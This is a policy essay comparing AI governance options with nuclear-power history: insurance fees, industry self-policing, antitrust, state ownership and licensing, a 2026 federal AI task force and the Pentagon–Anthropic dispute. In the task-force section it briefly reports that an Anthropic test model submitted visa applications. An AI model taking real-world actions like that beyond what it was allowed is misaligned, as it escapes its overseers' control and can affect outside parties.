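Suppose experts are asked whether a training run has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a certain disaster. If 30 per cent say yes and the typical prediction was that 15 per cent would, a yes scores ln(30/15), or about 0.7, and a no scores ln(70/85), or about –0.2. People who hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than others do, so each expert's best strategy is to answer honestly, provided most of the others do too. Developers would still gain from understating the danger, so Trout would ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

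This method can reveal what experts believe, but their beliefs may still be wrong. Trout's paper also recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. Unless the fee also reflected each developer's precautions, it would have the same fault as the nuclear fee.

Trout would spend some of the money on safety research that developers choose together. Under a formula called quadratic financing, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula therefore favours research that several companies need.

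Renee Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a system like the Price-Anderson Act for a broader range of AI accidents, including those in health care and self-driving cars. The system would have its own pricing model and government oversight. Henson argues that AI's harms are too unpredictable for insurers to price in the usual way, and that victims need compensation while the technology develops. The case for public money is weaker for these accidents than for catastrophes, because insurers already cover many medical and road accidents and can learn from frequent claims.

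A common objection to any backstop is that developers would keep the profits while the public carried the risk. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) makes this objection to Price-Anderson and adds that pooling gives an operator no financial reason to consider the particular dangers of its own plant. The claim about pooling is slightly overstated, since ANI charges more for badly run plants and crowded sites. But it holds for the retrospective premiums that owners would pay after a large accident, which are the same for every reactor.

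Trout answers that the public already carries the risk. No government could credibly promise to abandon victims after a disaster, so it might as well collect fees beforehand. This is a good argument for charging developers, but a weaker one for protecting them from liability. American law on space launches keeps more of the risk with the company, as *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries* explains. The launch company insures itself up to the largest loss that officials consider probable. The government may pay up to $1.5 billion above that, adjusted for inflation since 1988, and the company is liable for anything more.

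### Could AI developers police one another?

The closest AI counterpart to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes technical guidance, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models, much as INPO's members share reports of near misses. But the Forum does not inspect or grade its members, and a company that left would not lose its insurance.

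Other efforts supply a few of the missing parts. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a little like INPO's inspections, though METR publishes its conclusions and INPO does not. AVERI, a nonprofit that employs several contributors to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, promotes independent audits of frontier developers. AI executives pledged at the White House to use outside analysts, but the pledge is not binding, so a developer can still refuse an inspector or ignore the findings.

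INPO also had an easier start. In 1979 most American utilities sold electricity in separate territories at prices set by state regulators, so a utility could let another company's engineers inspect its plant without risking its customers. But an engineer from Google who inspected OpenAI would see a direct competitor's plans, so an AI institute would probably need its own permanent inspectors, with strict limits on what they could tell its members.

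Antitrust law could also limit how far rival firms can enforce safety together. The Sherman Act forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling rivals about a security flaw so that everyone can fix it carries little legal risk, but an agreement to hold back any model that fails a common test carries more, because it limits what customers can buy. A safety motive might not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings.

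Companies can also misuse a safety standard. In the 1980s makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep a rival's plastic conduit out of its model electrical code. In 1988 the Supreme Court let an antitrust verdict against one of the steel conduit makers stand. The largest AI developers could similarly write rules that only they could afford to follow.

Enforcing safety through a mutual insurer might carry less antitrust risk. A 1945 federal law exempts the business of insurance from most antitrust rules where states regulate it, so a mutual could probably base premiums on its members' safety. But the exemption does not cover boycotts. In 1993 the Supreme Court let states sue insurers accused of using boycotts to make other insurers reduce liability coverage. A mutual that refused to insure a new competitor of its members could face the same accusation,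 especially if the law made its insurance compulsory.

Congress could remove much of this uncertainty by requiring frontier developers to join an institute and having a public agency approve its rules. Most American stockbrokers already work under a similar arrangement. They must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that inspects and fines its members, while the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals. The AI institute would have an agency to turn to when a member ignored its warnings, as INPO had at Peach Bottom.

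## Should the state own the most dangerous systems, or license private owners?

An institute like the one for stockbrokers would leave frontier AI privately owned. The state could instead own the most dangerous systems, as the American government once owned all of the country's reactor fuel. Governments and private companies have each run some nuclear plants well and others badly. The record is clearer about regulators, because several of the worst failures happened where the safety regulator also had to promote nuclear power.

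### From state monopoly to private reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the wartime bomb programme from the Army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). According to *Nuclear Power*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, the government was to own all "special nuclear material" (plutonium and enriched uranium). *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that Congress was thinking mostly of weapons and secrecy, and that the Act allowed no commercial use of atomic energy.

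By 1954, the rivalry with the Soviet Union that had led Congress to keep companies out of nuclear power had become a reason to let them in. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would be first to offer power reactors to the world. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would drift towards Moscow if the Soviets won. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own and run reactors under licence, although the government still owned the fuel. The United States had no urgent need for the electricity, and Congress did not make the change to improve safety.

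Companies hesitated, because coal plants were cheaper and a nuclear accident could ruin a company. In January 1955 the AEC offered to do research for them, subsidise some of their own research, and lend them fuel without charge for seven years. By August, five companies or groups had announced plans. Many Democrats in Congress thought this was too slow. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore proposed that the AEC build six pilot plants itself, each with a different design, but Congress narrowly rejected their bill.

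Private ownership of fuel followed in 1964. President Lyndon Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called compulsory government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and promised that the government would keep the control it needed. Companies still needed a licence to hold the fuel. The government also kept the enrichment plants, which prepare uranium for reactors and can enrich it further for bombs. It did not privatise the enrichment business until 1998, so for decades private companies ran most of the reactors while the state ran the stage of fuel production with the greatest military danger.

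### State plants and private plants

Other countries divided the roles differently. The accidents in this table are the best-known ones that damaged fuel.

| Country | Owner of the plants | Regulator | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | EDF, a state company | Officials under government ministers; an independent authority since 2006 | Saint-Laurent, 1969 and 1980 |
| Soviet Union | Government ministries | A state inspectorate with little power over the ministries | Leningrad, 1975; Chernobyl, 1986 |
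| Japan | Mostly private utilities | An agency inside the industry ministry; an independent authority since 2012 | Fukushima, 2011 |
| United States | Mostly private utilities, with some public ones | The AEC; the NRC since 1975 | Fermi 1, 1966; Three Mile Island, 1979 |

France is the best case for state ownership. EDF built 58 pressurised water reactors to a few standard designs and has not had a meltdown in any of them. But the French regulator can overrule EDF on safety. In September 2017 it ordered EDF to shut down all four reactors at the Tricastin plant, because an earthquake could have broken a canal bank and flooded the site. EDF thought the order unnecessary but had to comply, although the state owned more than 80 per cent of the company.

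Soviet plants had no outsider with that power. In 1975, an accident at the Leningrad plant, which had the same type of reactor as Chernobyl, revealed several of the weaknesses that contributed to the 1986 explosion. Different ministries ran the two plants, and the lessons largely failed to reach Chernobyl's operators. State ownership did not prevent the secrecy that people usually expect from rival companies.

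Private owners in Japan also hid problems. In 2002 TEPCO admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years, sometimes to hide cracks in its reactors. Two years earlier, a former inspector for one of its contractors had reported the falsification to the government, and officials had given his name to TEPCO.

Ownership explains even less about the safety of reactors at sea. The US Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. One office, Naval Reactors, oversees reactor design, trains the crews and enforces the rules, despite the usual advice to separate those jobs. The Soviet navy was also state-owned but had several fatal reactor accidents, including one on the submarine K-19 in 1961.

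The United States has publicly owned power reactors too. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, shut down all five of its working reactors in 1985 because of safety and management problems, and one of them did not restart until 2007. The NRC licenses and inspects the TVA much as it does a private company. If the TVA had regulated itself, its managers would have decided alone when the plants were fit to run again.

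### When half of America's reactors changed hands

Comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effects of ownership from those of reactor design, wealth and politics. The best evidence about ownership comes from the United States, where utilities sold about half of the commercial reactors to independent power companies after states began to deregulate electricity in the late 1990s. The old owners had charged prices set by state regulators, while the new ones sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that companies chasing profit would neglect safety, and others expected better management.

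Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested these predictions using difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the reactors that were sold with the change at the others over the same years. This avoids counting industry-wide improvements as an effect of the sales. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that unplanned shutdowns fell from 1 a year to 0.6 at the sold reactors and from 1 to 0.8 at the others. The method would attribute a fall of only 0.2 a year to the sales.

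She found that several measures of safety improved after the sales. The reactors also produced more electricity. If output rose by about 10 per cent, as Davis and Wolfram found, incidents per unit of electricity would have fallen by about 9 per cent even at a reactor where the number of incidents stayed the same.

Market prices probably gave managers a stronger reason to avoid problems that shut a reactor down, as Hausman (2014) argues in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses almost $1 million in sales for every day it stands idle. Under price regulation, a utility could often pass much of the cost of replacement power on to its customers. The same incentive can tempt a manager to keep a damaged reactor running, as Davis-Besse's owner did in 2001, so it works best when a regulator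 can close the plant.

Hausman's study is good evidence that the profit motive need not make reactors less safe, but weak evidence about state ownership, because most of the sellers were private companies too. It measures the combined effect of market prices and new management, and many of the buyers already ran other reactors. The NRC inspected both groups throughout, so the study cannot show what private owners would do without a regulator. Common incidents also reveal little about the risk of a meltdown, which is too rare to measure this way.

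Some research suggests that governments can improve a plant without selling it, by giving its managers more independence. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) cites a study of Indian states that moved their coal plants into separate state-owned companies. Forced outages fell by 25 per cent. In Britain, breaking up and privatising the national electricity generator cut costs by an estimated 5 per cent. Both results concern efficiency rather than safety.

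In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found that publicly owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States broke environmental laws more often than private ones, and that regulators were less likely to penalise the public ones. They point out that a public body can't go bankrupt, and that a fine on it falls on taxpayers or customers, who may blame the regulator. An AI regulator could find a state laboratory harder to discipline than a company for the same reasons.

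### One agency with two jobs

The 1954 Act required the AEC to make nuclear weapons, encourage a civilian industry and protect the public from that industry's hazards. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would end nuclear power before it got started. Walker and Wellock conclude that the three jobs were incompatible in a single agency, because the AEC put weapons and promotion first.

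An early test came in 1956, when a group of utilities asked to build a fast breeder, a new kind of reactor, on Lake Erie. The AEC's own committee of safety experts had reservations, but the AEC granted a construction permit. In 1966, a loose metal plate blocked the coolant in the reactor, Fermi 1, and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

A more damaging episode began in late 1970, when researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model of a reactor core. The model was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real core. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break that had let the original coolant escape. The AEC, which had already diverted money from research on this problem to developing breeder reactors, tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional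 committee that supervised it. It did so partly because utilities wanted faster licences and its chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder.

The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, and larger tests later showed that emergency cooling worked better than critics had feared, so the AEC's engineers may have been right to stay calm. But the AEC hid the results, which gave people good reason to doubt its other assurances.

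President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which split up the AEC, on 11 October 1974, and the two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025) in *Atomic Fission*. The NRC took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Energy Department, took over most of the AEC's other work. Old habits outlasted the split because many of the NRC's staff came from the AEC. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that the AEC's enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced how the NRC regulated. The 2025 executive order, which has the NRC work under a national goal for new reactors, has revived that worry.

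Japan kept the regulation and promotion of nuclear power together for much longer. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Staff moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry, and retired officials often took jobs at utilities. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was supposed to check the agency's work. When the commission considered in the early 1990s whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, it asked the utilities to help write the reasons why plants didn't need to.

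In 2012, a Japanese parliamentary inquiry led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the Fukushima accident "man-made" and described regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. TEPCO, the plant's operator, was a private company, but its closeness to officials had much the same effect as the Soviet ministries' control over their inspectors.

The regulator that replaced the old agency in 2012 is outside the industry ministry, and the law restricts its staff from moving to bodies that promote nuclear power. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from running the company's largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, because of security lapses. The Japanese government controlled TEPCO by then and wanted the plant's earnings to help repay the money spent on Fukushima's victims, but the ban lasted until the end of 2023. A regulator can therefore act against a state-owned nuclear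 company even when this costs the state money, if the law makes the regulator independent enough.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a federal task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), he wrote that its purpose is to make sure the United States "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and it is also meant to protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.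 The group reports to the president and his chief of staff.

The announcement put promotion first, but some of the task force's work resembles policing. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first case concerned a test model at Anthropic that had submitted visa applications.

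The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability". But it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. The companies made their promises in the White House accord, which Trump has called "morally binding". An AI company that reported an incident late would risk angering the government, while a nuclear operator that did so could be fined or lose its licence.

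One possible outcome is closer to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows this kind of arrangement well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the stockbrokers' authority. Congress would probably have to pass a law to give an AI body similar powers.

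So far the task force mostly promotes AI and coordinates the government's work on it. It has begun to collect the information a regulator would need, but it cannot grant or withdraw licences. The AEC also combined promotion with oversight, but had much more legal power. An earlier order, from June, was likewise meant both to strengthen cybersecurity and to maintain American leadership, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests make it hard to trust the administration to oversee AI.

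A separate Justice Department task force, announced in November, has a narrower job and is meant to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", according to Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. That description fits people who misuse AI better than it fits developers.

Michael's role creates a further conflict. He collects incident reports from several frontier AI developers while working for the Pentagon, one of their largest customers. The Pentagon was also fighting one of those developers in court.

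### The Pentagon against Anthropic

According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the dispute began when the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally uses for companies from hostile countries. The label can keep a company out of government contracts and make other contractors avoid it.

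The Pentagon used two laws, so two courts heard the case. One law covers defence purchasing, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation made under it on 26 March. The other covers purchasing across the government, and challenges under it go to the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Anthropic's brief to that court (2026). At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could simply not buy the model if it didn't like it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

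In late August the California court ruled that the first designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Pentagon kept treating the company as a risk, according to the OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that the appeals court upheld the second designation two to one on 25 September, and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

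The government's position is somewhat persuasive, because a military can't easily rely on a supplier that might restrict its product during a war, and voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. But the government could have bought from another company instead of using a security law against Anthropic, which had refused to drop two safety limits.

The case complicates the argument for state ownership, because a state laboratory could not have refused the Pentagon on its own authority. Its staff could have objected or resigned, but the state could still have removed the limits. Licensing carries a similar danger if the licensing agency answers directly to the president. The agency could use its power to close unsafe developers to threaten those that refuse to cooperate, so an AI regulator would need protection from the government agencies that buy AI.

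### A single state project

Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for state ownership, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that a country cannot leave in the hands of oligarchs. He attacks Anthropic for suggesting, by his account, that regulators should block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Someone would have to choose such a threshold under any system, but Ackerman objects to private companies choosing it.

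Others have reached a similar idea from the opposite political direction. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the American government would take over superintelligence development to beat China. That year a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would also have the Energy Secretary consider nationalisation among the options for dealing with superintelligence.

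The strongest argument for a single project is that it would end the race between American companies. Nobody would need to release a model early to please investors, and the government could guard the weights as it guards weapon designs. Naval Reactors is an encouraging example of a disciplined state programme.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought objected in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a single project would give whoever controlled it enormous power. Rival companies can expose one another's failures, and customers can switch between them. If one government controlled the only frontier model, a president could use it against political opponents, and few people outside the project would know what the model could do. Hadshar and Davidson also warned that an official American project could make China race harder.

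The American nuclear weapons complex gives some support to the worry about secrecy under state ownership. The government owned the plants, hired contractors to run them and for decades largely regulated itself. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a plutonium plant near Denver, over environmental crimes. The Energy Department expects to spend more than $500 billion cleaning up its old nuclear sites.

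If the federal government owned the most dangerous AI systems, it could recruit skilled staff more easily by paying contractors to run the laboratories, as it does at Los Alamos. This would avoid the federal pay scale, which stops at around $250,000, a fraction of what even an average AI specialist can earn in industry, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The law is a larger obstacle than staffing. The Constitution requires fair compensation for property the government takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Buying out the leading developers would cost an enormous sum, and a long fight over it could distract them from safety.

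The history of uranium enrichment suggests that the state could own only the riskiest stage of AI development, such as the data centres that hold unreleased models with dangerous abilities, and let companies sell the models that pass its tests. This would be easier to defend than nationalising everything, but it would need a clearer line between dangerous and ordinary models than anyone has yet drawn.

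### Public models and public shares

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, have argued since 2023 that the state should build its own AI without taking over anyone else's. *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) calls for limits on the power of big technology companies and for "building AI that works for everyone". Switzerland has tried the idea on a small scale. In 2025 its public universities released Apertus, a model whose weights, code and training data anyone can inspect.

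Public models would help a regulator because the state would employ people who had built one. They would also give hospitals and government offices a fallback if a private model had to be shut down. But a modest public model like Apertus does not make the most dangerous private ones safer, and a public frontier model would cost billions of dollars and make the state a competitor in AI development. The Gore-Holifield bill also tied public ownership to competition, since its supporters wanted six public reactors mainly to catch up with Britain and the Soviet Union.

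State shareholdings have had more political support in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to create a $7 trillion fund that would hold shares in AI companies on the public's behalf. Wilkins and Tucker's *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) defends public stakes in large companies for their "civic dividends". Some Republicans also support the idea, which Techdirt criticises in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). The Trump administration bought about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and by June 2026 officials were considering stakes in AI companies, according to Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026).

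If AI companies become extremely rich, state-owned shares would give everyone part of the gains. The state already stands to pay for the largest accidents, so it is reasonable for it to share in the profits. Voting shares would also let the state question managers without passing a law.

A government that owns shares in a developer loses money when its regulator acts against the company. Suppose the government owned 10 per cent of a developer worth $1 trillion, and an order to withdraw its main model cut the company's value by a fifth. The order would cost taxpayers $20 billion on paper, and officials would know this before they signed it. They might also be more lenient with companies the government partly owned than with competitors. Putting the shares in a fund without voting rights, run separately from the regulator, would reduce the problem. Japan's ban on TEPCO suggests that such a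 separation can hold, but Japan created it only in response to a disaster.

### Private companies, with or without licences

The main advantage of licensing over state ownership is that it keeps the developer and the regulator apart. A regulator with no shares, products or sales targets can order a shutdown without harming itself. Altman asked for licensing in 2023 but later changed his mind, while ControlAI still wants it. Hausman's results suggest that private owners can respond well to a regulator that can stop them from earning money.

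A licensing agency could still be captured, as Japan's was. The AI industry is small and rich, and an official who understands frontier models could earn far more by joining a developer. Congress could let the agency set its own pay, as it does for banking regulators, and cover the cost with fees on developers. It could also make senior staff wait before taking industry jobs. These measures would make capture less likely, but the agency would still depend on developers for much of its information.

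Adam Thierer distrusts all these forms of government control. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for the state to manage or own the new technology in the name of safety, jobs or shared wealth. He has long preferred to let people innovate without permission and to use ordinary law, including lawsuits, when they cause harm. Weil also makes liability central but does not rely on it alone.

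Thierer's approach would let developers move fastest and would leave no agency for them to capture. It would also give a president fewer ways to punish a company he disliked, though the Pentagon and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic without any licensing law. The approach works reasonably well for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Larger harms would bankrupt the company, and the government would probably have to compensate the victims even though no official could have checked the system beforehand.
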